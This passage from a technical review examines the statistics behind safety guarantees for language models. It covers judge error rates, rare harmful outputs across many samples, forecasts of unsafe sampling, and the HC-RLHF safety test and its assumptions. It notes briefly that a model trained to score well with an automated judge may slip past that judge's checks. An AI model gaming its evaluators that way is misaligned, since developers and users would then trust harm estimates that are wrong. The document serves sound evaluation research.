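The correction fails if the judge's error rates change. If the new model's harmful outputs are subtler and the judge catches only 60% of them, the judge flags 10% + 50% × 30% = 25% of outputs when the model's harm rate is 30%. In the earlier example with a 25% limit, such a model would pass about half the time. Feng and colleagues' tests could not reveal this, because the calibration and judged outputs always came from the same population. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) describes the same limitation in an evaluation where the 288 calibration items came from a separate audit. A larger audit would have narrowed the interval, but the evaluator would still have had to assume that the audit's error rates applied to the evaluation.

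### No human labels for the new model

Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, consider an evaluator who has no human labels for the new task but has both human and machine-generated data for past tasks, such as earlier models that people and an automated judge both rated. For each past task, the method computes an interval for the gap between the human and machine-generated data. It then shifts and widens the machine-based interval for the new task to allow for gaps of that size.

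The guarantee requires the tasks to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the new task with the past ones would not change their joint distribution. The new task's gap is then equally likely to have any rank among all the gaps. With 40 past tasks and a 90% interval, the method uses the lowest and highest endpoints of the 40 gap intervals.

Tan and Zrnic point out that real data can't show the exact coverage, because the true value for each task is only estimated from a sample. They therefore simulated survey questions whose true proportions were known. They drew each true proportion from a beta distribution, and the machine-generated proportion differed from it by a normal error with a mean of 5 percentage points and a standard deviation of 10. Each question had 1,000 real and 2,000 machine-generated responses, and they redrew everything 1,000 times.

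| Nominal coverage | Machine-generated responses alone | With 40 past tasks | With 100 past tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9.6% | 97.5% | 96.1% |
| 90% | 12.7% | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| 95% | 14.6% | 99.7% | 99.6% |

The uncorrected 90% intervals were only about 3 percentage points wide, so they usually missed the true proportion. A one-sided 95% upper bound from the same responses would miss less often, about a quarter of the time, because the machine-generated proportions were too high on average. If the average error were 5 points in the other direction, the bound would miss more than 60% of the time.

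The corrected 90% intervals were about 50 percentage points wide, far too wide to certify a low harm rate. The method did better on real ratings of 73 models from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where the automated judge's errors varied less. The corrected intervals for the share of comparisons each model won had a median width of 6.7 points and contained the human result for all 73 models. Intervals calculated as if the judge made no errors contained it for 19% of the models. But even a margin of a few points is too large for a harm limit of 1%.

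The guarantee is also an average over tasks, so it can hold even if the method fails every time for one unusual kind of model, as long as such models are rare among the tasks. A developer who trains a new model to score well with the judge may produce that kind of model, and the judge's errors on earlier models would then be a poor guide to its errors on the new one.

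## Harmful outputs that appear only after many samples

A harm rate that is negligible for one output can make harm likely over many. If each output is independently harmful with probability p, the chance of at least one harmful output in N samples is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The model produces one harmful output a day on average, and the chance of at least one on any given day is 63%. A developer who cannot accept even one such output needs an upper bound on the N-sample risk, which is the chance of at least one harmful output in N samples.

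Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five openly available chat models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next piece of text, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful response to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automated judge labelled the responses, and its errors also accumulate over many samples. With 10,000 samples per request, a judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless responses would flag at least one response to 63% of requests, even if every response was harmless.

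When prompts differ in their harm rates, the risk of at least one harmful output depends on whether the N samples come from one prompt or from many. Suppose half of all prompts have a harm rate of 2% and the other half never lead to harm. If 100 users each send a new random prompt, the risk depends only on the average rate of 1% and is 63.4%. If one user sends the same random prompt 100 times, the risk is 86.7% for half of the prompts and zero for the rest, or 43.4% on average.

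### Substituting an estimate for p

The obvious way to estimate the N-sample risk is to estimate p and put the estimate into the formula. This gives too low an answer on average, even though the estimate of p is unbiased. Take a population of prompts that all have p = 1%, and let N = 100, so the true risk is 63.4% for every prompt. An evaluator who draws 100 samples from each prompt gets these results:

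| Harmful outputs in 100 samples | Share of prompts | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | 0% |
| 1 | 37.0% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 18.5% | 86.7% |
| 3 or more | 7.9% | 95% or more |

The average estimate is 47%. The risk curve flattens as p grows, so overestimating p raises the estimated risk by less than an equal underestimate lowers it.

An error bar doesn't correct this bias. The estimates average 47% with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points, so with 100 prompts the normal-approximation upper bound is about 47% + 1.645 × 37%/√100 = 53%. The bound falls below the true value more than 99% of the time, and adding prompts moves it closer to 47%.

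Drawing more samples from each prompt reduces the bias. With 1,000 samples per prompt, the average estimate is 61.6%, but the bound from 100 prompts still misses about half the time. With 1,000 prompts, the bound again misses almost always, because the margin is smaller than the bias.

The original 10,000 samples are enough for a valid bound if the evaluator uses them differently. They record for each prompt whether any of its 100 samples was harmful, which happens with probability 63.4%. This is a yes/no outcome, so Clopper-Pearson applies, provided the prompts are independent draws. If 63 of the 100 prompts produced harm, the upper bound on the average risk is 71%. With n samples per prompt, k of them harmful, and n larger than N, the evaluator can use the share of all possible sets of N samples that contain no harm:

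estimated chance of no harm = C(n − k, N) / C(n, N).

This estimate is unbiased for every p. When n is smaller than N, no unbiased estimate exists, because the average of any estimate is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while the risk is a polynomial of degree N.

### Transforming a bound for one prompt

For a single prompt, the evaluator can compute the Clopper-Pearson bound U on p and then report 1 − (1 − U)ᴺ. Because the risk rises with p, this number is below the true risk exactly when U is below p, so the miss rate is the same as before.

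The result is valid but often tells the evaluator very little. After 100 harmless samples, U is 2.95%, and the bound on the risk in another 100 samples is 95%. This is no coincidence, since Clopper-Pearson sets (1 − U)¹⁰⁰ to 5%. After n harmless samples, the bound for N future ones is 1 − δ^(N/n):

| Harmless samples | Bound on p | Bound on the risk in 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 95% |
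| 1,000 | 0.299% | 25.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 3.0% |

To lower the bound on the risk to 10%, the evaluator needs about 28 harmless test samples for every future sample. Lowering it to 1% takes about 298, so a prompt that users will send a million times would need about 298 million.

### Predicting the first unsafe output

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) study T, the number of samples a prompt takes to produce its first unsafe output. They want a lower bound L, computed from the prompt's text, such that T is at least L for 90% of new prompts. If p, the chance that a single output is unsafe, were known for each prompt, L would follow from the formula for the N-sample risk. For p = 1%, the chance that the first ten outputs are all safe is 90.4%, so L is 11. For p = 0.01%, L is 1,054.

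The difficulty is that limited sampling cuts the answer off. If an evaluator draws 100 samples from a prompt with p = 0.01%, there is a 99% chance that none is unsafe, and the evaluator learns only that T is above 100. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while most patients are still alive, and Davidov and colleagues adapt a method from that field:

1. Train a model to predict, for any prompt and any share τ, the number of samples within which a share τ of attempts would have produced an unsafe output.
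2. For each prompt in a separate calibration set, decide at random, before sampling, whether to draw as many samples as the prediction requires or none at all.
3. For each τ, estimate how often T falls below the prediction. Each observed miss counts in inverse proportion to the probability that its prompt was chosen for sampling, as in importance weighting.
4. Use the largest τ for which the estimated miss rate is at most 10%, provided that it is also at most 10% for every smaller τ.

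The probabilities in step 2 determine how well this works. Suppose the budget averages 100 samples per prompt, and one prompt needs 100,000. If every prompt gets the same expected number of samples, that prompt has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being chosen, so a miss on it counts as 1,000 misses. With 45,000 calibration prompts, that miss adds 2.2 percentage points to the estimated miss rate.

### Prompts with known unsafe probabilities

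To measure coverage, Davidov and colleagues generated 100,000 synthetic prompts, each a list of ten numbers related to its probability of producing an unsafe output. This probability is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for 90% of the prompts, and between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 for the rest. They trained on 45,000 prompts with 500 outputs each, calibrated on another 45,000 and tested on the remaining 10,000. Because they knew every probability, they could calculate each bound's coverage without drawing test outputs. They repeated the calibration 20 times at each sampling budget, and the budgets ranged from an average of 10 samples per prompt to 1,200.

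| Version | Use of the sampling budget | Coverage (target 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | None, uses the model's 10% prediction directly | Too low |
| Naive | Random limit unrelated to the prompt | Far too low with small budgets, too high with large ones |
| Basic | Same expected number of samples for every prompt | Around 90% with medium and large budgets, but very variable |
| Trimmed | As basic, with a cap on every bound | Close to 90% at every budget |
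| Optimised | As trimmed, with probabilities chosen to minimise the average weight | Close to 90%, with the least variation |

The cap in the last two versions keeps every weight at or below 10, which makes the bound less informative for the safest prompts. With a budget of 100 samples per prompt, no bound can exceed 1,000, although the correct bound for a prompt with a one-in-a-million probability is about 105,000. As the budget grew, the optimised bounds approached those of an oracle given every prompt's probability.

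These results show that the optimised version meets its target on average. But like the uncorrected rule for abstention thresholds, its rule compares an estimated miss rate with 10% without adding a margin. Its true coverage should therefore be slightly below 90% in roughly half of all calibrations. The shortfall is small here because 45,000 prompts and a maximum weight of 10 keep the standard error of the estimated miss rate below about half a percentage point.

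The theorem behind the method allows for a larger shortfall. With probability 1 − δ over the calibration data, it guarantees coverage of 90% minus

√((2γ² + 5) · ln(1/δ) / n),

where γ is the largest weight and n is the number of calibration prompts. For γ = 10, n = 45,000 and δ = 5%, the guaranteed coverage is only 78%. Twenty runs are too few to check that 5%.

The theorem covers outputs that depend on earlier ones, such as when an attacker revises a prompt after each refusal. The synthetic experiment drew every output independently, so it did not test that case.

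### A future outcome and a fixed rate

More data brings a Clopper-Pearson bound closer to the harm rate p, which is fixed. It can't remove the uncertainty in T, because T is a random outcome that hasn't happened yet. Even an evaluator who knew p exactly would see T fall below a 90% bound about 10% of the time.

The 90% is also an average over prompts. In the synthetic population, an evaluator could give every prompt a bound of 308, ignoring its contents. Coverage would be 90%, but the riskiest prompts would produce an unsafe output before the bound 26% of the time, and the safest tenth at most 0.3% of the time. Davidov and colleagues warn that users can't expect 90% coverage among prompts selected for their especially high or low bounds. A developer might well want to select prompts this way, for example to skip further checks on those with high bounds.

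For the same reason, the method doesn't limit the chance of at least one harmful output in a whole deployment. If users send 1,000 different prompts and repeat each one up to its bound, about 100 of the prompts can be expected to produce an unsafe output.

Unlike a bound on the harm rate, a predictive bound can be tested on real prompts without a known population, because testers can observe T by sampling until an unsafe output appears. Davidov and colleagues did this with 99,442 sentence openings, a small Llama model and an automated toxicity classifier. With about 20,000 test prompts, the standard error of the coverage is only 0.2 percentage points. The optimised version's coverage was again close to 90%. The uncalibrated version's coverage had been too low on the synthetic prompts but was too high on the real ones. Its bounds sometimes exceeded the researchers' budget of 2,400 outputs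 per prompt, so they could give only a range for its coverage.

### Brute-force sampling as the true value

For a fixed rate, the closest substitute for a known population is to sample a real model so many times that the error becomes negligible. Angell and colleagues used this approach to check a method that estimates small harm rates from fewer samples. The method alters a model's internal activations so that it produces harmful outputs more often, draws samples from the altered model, and uses importance weights to estimate the original model's rate. They compared estimates from 1,000 weighted samples with the share of harmful outputs in 10,000 ordinary samples, and the two mostly agreed.

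The comparison leaves out every request whose 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful output. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, a request is left out 90% of the time. In the other 10% of cases, the reference value is at least 1 in 10,000, so a perfect estimate looks at least ten times too low. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the reference is noisy for very rare harms. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too low to check by brute-force sampling.

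They also tried 25 rewordings of each request. For each of 100 requests, they took the rewording with the highest estimated rate of harmful responses and drew 100 new samples. Llama-3.1-8B produced at least one harmful response for 61% of these rewordings, compared with 11% of the original requests. This is good evidence that high estimates help identify wordings that produce harmful responses. However, a safety case depends on the low estimates, which can be too low if the altered model rarely produces some kind of harm that the original model does produce.

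Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, drew far more samples by using tiny models with one, two or four layers. They ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random text inputs from each of eight distributions. This gave them near-exact probabilities that a particular token (a word or part of a word) would be the model's top choice. They then tested estimation methods on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, allowing each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

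Wu and Hilton did not test coverage, because the methods they tested produce single estimates without upper bounds. They scored an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so the score penalises underestimates more heavily, but it doesn't measure how often they occur. The score is infinite for an estimate of zero, which some methods often gave, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each estimate with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens. A real evaluator wouldn't have those true probabilities, so a coverage test would have to use the unadjusted estimates.

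Even 4.3 billion samples are too few for the lowest probabilities in the range. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that an event with probability 10⁻⁹ is expected to occur only about four times, so the reference value has a relative standard error of 48%. The error is 15% at 10⁻⁸ and 4.8% at 10⁻⁷. When they removed the noisiest reference values, their method beat an earlier one less consistently. In a coverage test at 10⁻⁹, this noise alone would cause a bound 30% above the true probability to be wrongly counted as a miss about a quarter of the time. A coverage test would be possible at 10⁻⁵, where the relative error is only 0.5%.

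Another result from Parulekar and Liu suggests that such a test would show that confidence intervals based on the variation between repeated runs exclude the true value for most tokens. They ran two methods five times on each of 264 combinations of token, model and input distribution. Repeated runs for the same token usually differed by a tenth of an order of magnitude or less, but the errors varied between tokens by 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. Both methods rely on approximations of the model's internal activations, and repeating a run doesn't correct a bad approximation. Parulekar and Liu say that their estimates are not certified bounds.

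### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict risks in deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. For queries with harm probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful output is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

A few queries with a high probability of producing a harmful output often account for most of the risk, and a small test may contain none of them. The method takes the ten highest probabilities in the test, fits a straight line to how quickly such values become rarer (after taking logarithms), and extends the line to the size of the deployment. In most of the experiments, the harmful output was one fixed sentence. Its probability can be calculated exactly from the model's output probabilities, so the true values had no sampling error.

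Jones and colleagues measured the size of their forecasts' errors but not coverage, and they left uncertainty estimates to future work. Their forecasts of the highest probability in a deployment were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the data. An underestimate rate of 34% is reasonable for a forecast meant to be close to the true value, but a developer who used the forecast as an upper bound would be wrong about a third of the time.

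A valid bound at this scale would be useless without some assumption about the queries missing from the test. Suppose a test of 1,000 queries finds that every harm probability is exactly zero. Without further assumptions, a valid bound on the average harm rate still can't be below 0.299%, because the test could have missed a rare query that always leads to harm. The same problem arises with the weighted losses computed from an old policy's records. At a rate of 0.299%, harm is almost certain over 100,000 new queries. The forecast instead assumes that the straight line continues beyond the tested range, and it is only as good as that assumption.

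Angell and colleagues make a similar forecast without fitting a line. They estimate the share F of requests whose harm rate is below some threshold, then predict a probability of 1 − Fⁿ that at least one of n new requests will exceed it. Because this again puts an estimate into a curved formula, the forecast is too low on average. If no tested request exceeds the threshold, the forecast is zero for any n. The forecasts matched the results well, but the researchers had randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, using 30% for estimation and 70% for checking, so rewordings of the same request usually appeared in both parts.

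Clopper-Pearson would give a valid forecast if the requests were independent and their harm rates known. If no request in the 30% were above the threshold, the upper bound on the chance of finding one in the other 70% would be 1 − 0.05^(70/30) = 99.9%.

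## Retraining a language model thirty times without a known population

An experimenter can easily draw thousands of outputs from a finished language model, but testing a training algorithm requires a new model for every trial. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such algorithm, HC-RLHF, which applies the Seldonian design from the résumé example to language models. It tests its candidate on separate data and returns nothing if the candidate fails. The researchers checked the guarantee with 30 training runs on existing data, where nobody knew the true value exactly.

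### A reward model, a cost model and a safety test

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, a scoring model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to get high scores. *Safe RLHF* (2023) uses two scoring models, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, and maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below zero.

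HC-RLHF keeps the two scoring models. Its cost model C follows the Bradley-Terry formula, under which the probability that people find response A more harmful than response B is

1 / (1 + exp(C(B) − C(A))).

The algorithm then takes four steps:

1. Split the prompts into a training part and a safety part.
2. Train the language model for high reward, subject to a pessimistic limit: average cost + K × (standard deviation of the costs) ≤ τ, where τ is the user's limit.
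3. Generate a response to each safety prompt, score it with the cost model, and compute the Student's t upper bound on the average cost.
4. Return the model if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The pessimistic limit makes the candidate likely to pass. With 4,000 safety prompts and δ = 10%, the t bound adds a margin of only 1.28/√4,000 = 0.02 standard deviations to the observed average. Chittepu and colleagues set K much higher:

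K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n,

where B is the training batch size, n is the number of safety prompts, and each t is the matching quantile of Student's distribution. If B is the 128 responses that their four processors handled per step, K is about 0.5, or 25 times the margin in the safety test. Counting B per processor makes K larger still. A candidate that meets this limit has an average cost about 30 standard errors below τ.

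### No unsafe model in 30 trials

Chittepu and colleagues ran the check on Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest of their three models, with τ = 0 and δ = 10%. For each trial, they resampled a training set of 1,000 from existing data, ran the algorithm, and measured the returned model's average cost on a large held-out dataset. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and none had an average cost above zero.

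With no unsafe returns in 30 trials, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the unsafe-return rate is 9.5%, just below the allowed 10%. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is 11.6%, just above it. The reported standard deviation of zero doesn't reflect this uncertainty. An algorithm with a true rate of 10% would have no unsafe returns in 30 trials 4.2% of the time, and one with a true rate of 5% would have none 21% of the time.

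The candidates are a bigger problem than the sample size. Every candidate was safe and passed, so a safety test that approved everything would have produced the same result. As in the résumé experiment, a low unsafe-return rate may be due to the candidates rather than the bound.

The candidates were probably far below the limit. In the paper's main comparison, the cost model scored 98% to 99% of the responses from HC-RLHF's version of Qwen2-1.5B as safe. If the costs were roughly normal, their average was about two standard deviations below zero. Even with 200 safety prompts, such a model would be nearly 30 standard errors below the limit. It would still pass if a programmer had left out the margin or subtracted it instead of adding it.

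The researchers could have used the same 30 runs to get some evidence about the bound, by comparing it in each trial with the average cost on the held-out data and recording a miss if the bound was lower. The distance from the limit doesn't affect this comparison, because adding a constant to every cost moves the bound and the average equally. A t bound with δ = 10% should miss about three times in 30. But the held-out set has to be much larger than the safety set. If they were the same size, a correct bound would appear to miss 18% of the time, because the held-out average would be as noisy as the safety-set average used in the bound.

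A further experiment varied the limit, using Llama3.2-3B, 72,000 training samples and 4,000 safety prompts. Chittepu and colleagues trained one model per method at each limit:

| Limit on average cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| HC-RLHF | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

One safe model at a given limit is compatible with an unsafe-return rate of up to 95% at that limit. Even if all five limits had the same rate, five safe models would show only that it is below 45%. Safe RLHF has no safety test and still produced a safe model at three of the five limits, so a safe result at those three is no evidence that HC-RLHF's test works. The results at −9 and −12 are mild evidence that training under a pessimistic limit keeps the average cost lower.

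### When the cost model is wrong

In both experiments, a language model counted as safe if its responses had a low enough average score from the learned cost model. The same cost model guided the training and supplied the scores for the safety test. If it fails to detect some kind of harm, the error affects every stage, and more trials or held-out prompts would not reveal it.

HC-RLHF's guarantee is about average cost being below zero, but nothing in its cost model's training objective ties zero to the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference in cost between two responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to every cost would fit people's choices equally well. It would also turn an average cost of −7 into 3, and a model that had passed at a limit of zero would fail. *Safe RLHF* avoids this problem by using labels that mark each response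 as safe or unsafe. Extra terms in its training objective assign a cost of zero to a hypothetical response exactly on the boundary, and push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below. Chittepu and colleagues dropped those terms.

Labels don't solve the problem completely. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that k responses to a prompt provide k labels but k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a harmless response's cost above zero. They also compared Safe RLHF's cost model with human judgments of 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF model, each to a different prompt. People judged at least 714 of the responses to be safe. The cost model marked only 94 as safe, and people judged eight of those to be unsafe.

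This evidence is indirect, since Pandit and colleagues were promoting a rival cost model, and HC-RLHF's cost model differs from both theirs and the one in which they found errors. Most of those errors were also on the cautious side. But the errors are large enough that a low average cost needs checking against human labels before anyone treats it as a low harm rate.

Averaging causes a separate problem, because very low costs on some prompts can make up for high costs on others. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If 95% of responses have a cost of −10 and the other 5% have a cost of 20, the average is −8.5, so the model meets a limit of −7 even though one response in 20 has a cost far above zero.

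Chittepu and colleagues did use one outside judge, GPT-4o mini, to compare responses from the Llama versions of HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF on 100 prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's response less harmful on 46 prompts, more harmful on 29 and tied on 25. This is modest evidence that a lower learned cost goes with less harm, but a comparison between two models doesn't establish how often either one is harmful.

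A guarantee can also apply to the true quantity instead of a learned score. Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025), in *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, describe an algorithm that learns from preference data and limits the probability of returning a policy worse than the starting one under the true reward, which the algorithm has no access to. They tested it on simulated control tasks, where the experimenter can know the true reward, so the test can expose errors in what the algorithm has learned about people's preferences.

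### What the proof assumes

Chittepu and colleagues derive their guarantee from a theorem and use the 30 trials to illustrate it, which is sensible when each trial takes so much computation. They acknowledge that a single trial can't establish that Safe RLHF's failure rate is low enough, but say that HC-RLHF provides its guarantee whatever the limit or the size of the dataset. The core of the proof, that the algorithm returns an unsafe model only if the bound fails to hold, is also sound.

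The theorem assumes, however, that the individual cost scores are normally distributed, and I see no reason to expect this of learned costs. After safety training, I would expect many low scores and a few high ones, and this kind of skew makes an upper bound fall below the true mean too often. The paper states the t bound as a lower limit on the mean and then uses it as an upper limit, which is fine for a symmetric distribution but not for a skewed one.

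Simulations of the same bound confirm the problem for small samples. In *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021), the t upper bound fell below the true mean more than the allowed 5% of the time on a right-skewed distribution, and even on a uniform one. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) also notes that the t bound has no guaranteed coverage on skewed data, although it is often tighter than valid alternatives. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) cites a recommendation to have at least 4,815 observations before using Student's t on exponential data, which have a skewness of 2.

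HC-RLHF's 4,000 safety prompts fall short of that recommendation, but the recommendation is strict. The standard approximation for the effect of skewness on a one-sided bound with δ = 10% is

miss rate ≈ 10% + 12.5% × skewness/√n.

For exponential costs, this gives 10.4% with 4,000 prompts and 11.8% with 200. The normality assumption is therefore false but nearly harmless when the safety set is large and the skew is moderate. It becomes a serious problem only if a few responses have very large costs.

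Chittepu and colleagues mention that Hoeffding's inequality could replace the t bound if the costs were bounded. Bradley-Terry costs are unbounded, but a cost model could instead output a probability of harm between 0 and 1, as Pandit and colleagues' does. With 4,000 prompts and δ = 10%, Hoeffding's margin would then be 1.7 percentage points. A developer who accepted that margin could drop the normality assumption.

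### A real dataset as the population

When full-size training runs are too expensive to repeat, an experimenter can still run the full test with a known population on a smaller model. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, tested confidence intervals for a neural network's predictions by generating data from a formula they had chosen. In each of 16 settings of their main experiment, they drew 100 new datasets and retrained small networks on every one. Their 95% intervals had coverage between 95% and 100%, while the coverage of an existing method fell as low as 86%.

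The other option is to treat a large real dataset as the population, as Qiu did with benchmark results, and draw small samples from it. This works well when the dataset is far larger than the samples.

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference*, tested their intervals by sampling from the answers of 96,200 people to 235 survey questions. Their method adds answers written by a language model to a small human sample. It uses earlier questions to estimate how many artificial answers an interval can include, and with what weight, before coverage drops below 90%. They calibrated the method on three fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest, using samples of 10, 30 or 50 human answers, and repeated this 50 times with new splits and samples. They treated the average of everyone's answers to a question as its true value. Coverage stayed above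 90% for both language models at every weight they tried.

The intervals were wide enough to make this fairly easy. Answers ranged from −1 to 1, and Huang and Wang used the empirical Bernstein interval. With 10 human answers and nothing added, one term of its margin alone is 1.91, so the interval includes the whole scale unless the sample average is within about 0.1 of either end. The method shortened intervals by 42% to 53% for samples of 10 and 30, but the original intervals for samples of 10 contained almost no information.

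An experimenter can draw the samples with or without replacement. Drawing with replacement keeps the draws independent. Drawing without replacement avoids including the same person twice, but the draws are then slightly dependent. Müller, Luo and Barber (2025), in *Are all models wrong?*, use the fact that, for samples of size n from N records, the two methods differ by at most

n²/(2N)

in total variation, which is the largest difference in probability that they can give to any event. For n = 100 and N = 96,200, this is 5.2%, so a miss rate measured one way is within 5.2 percentage points of the miss rate measured the other way.

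That is a worst case, and it is about as large as a typical δ. It reflects the 5% chance that a sample drawn with replacement includes someone twice, which hardly affects an average. The standard error of an average of 100 answers is only 0.05% smaller without replacement. Repeats matter more for an algorithm that splits its data, because copies of one record can end up in both the training and the safety part. Drawing 1,000 records with replacement from 72,000 produces about seven repeated pairs, too few to matter much, but drawing 1,000 from only 1,000 produces about 500. An experimenter can avoid the problem by splitting the original records first and then resampling within each part.

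A failure in such a test is conclusive, apart from simulation error. A rule claimed to be valid for every population must be valid for a finite dataset sampled with replacement, so if it misses too often there, the claim is false. A pass is weaker evidence, because the dataset may lack cases found in the wider population. A kind of case that makes up 1 in 100,000 of the population has a 38% chance of being absent from 96,200 records. If a particular kind of case doesn't appear in the records, we can be 95% confident that it makes up less than about 1 in 32,000 of the population.

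How much such rare, unseen cases matter depends on how large their values can be. A survey answer must be between −1 and 1, so cases that rare can shift the average by at most 0.00006, but costs with no limit can shift it by any amount. Suppose a developer generates and scores responses to 72,000 prompts and treats the scores as the population. An unseen kind of response could make up as much as 1 in 24,000 of the real population. Its average cost would have to be nearly 500 standard deviations above that of the other responses to shift the overall average by the margin in HC-RLHF's safety test. A learned score is unlikely to vary that much, but a cost in money or injuries might.

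### Testing the bound at the limit

The safety test takes only a list of cost scores as input, so an experimenter can check it without training a language model, just as a fixed unfair line can test the bound in the résumé example. In each trial, the experimenter simulates 4,000 scores from a distribution whose mean is just above the limit. With δ = 10%, at most a tenth of the trials should pass. Ten thousand trials take seconds on a laptop and measure the pass rate with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. That is enough to distinguish a pass rate of 11% from one of 10%, since about 5,700 trials give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

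The scores can also come from a real model. The developer scores one trained model's responses to a large set of prompts, adds a constant so that their average is just above the limit, and draws thousands of safety sets from the shifted scores. This keeps the skew of the real scores and puts their average where errors happen. The method doesn't check whether the training process used any of the safety prompts, but the developer can check that by comparing the training prompts with the safety prompts.

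Rare high costs have to be added by hand. In the populations below, most costs are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and a small share are higher by a fixed amount. The overall mean is just above the limit in every row. These are the approximate probabilities that the t test with δ = 10% wrongly passes:

| Share of high costs | Height above the rest | 200 safety prompts | 4,000 safety prompts |
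|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 14% | 11% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 15% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 200 | 27% | 36% |

In the last row, a larger safety set makes the test worse. A set of 4,000 prompts still has a 37% chance of containing no high cost, and its margin is so small that nearly all sets without one pass. With 200 prompts, 95% of sets contain no high cost, but the wider margin stops most of them from passing.

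The same simulation can catch mistakes in the code. As printed, HC-RLHF's safety test compares the bound on the average cost with zero without subtracting the limit τ. This made no difference in the 30 trials, where τ was zero. If the code also omits τ, then at a limit of −9 it will pass simulated costs with a mean just above −9 in almost every trial, instead of in a tenth of them.
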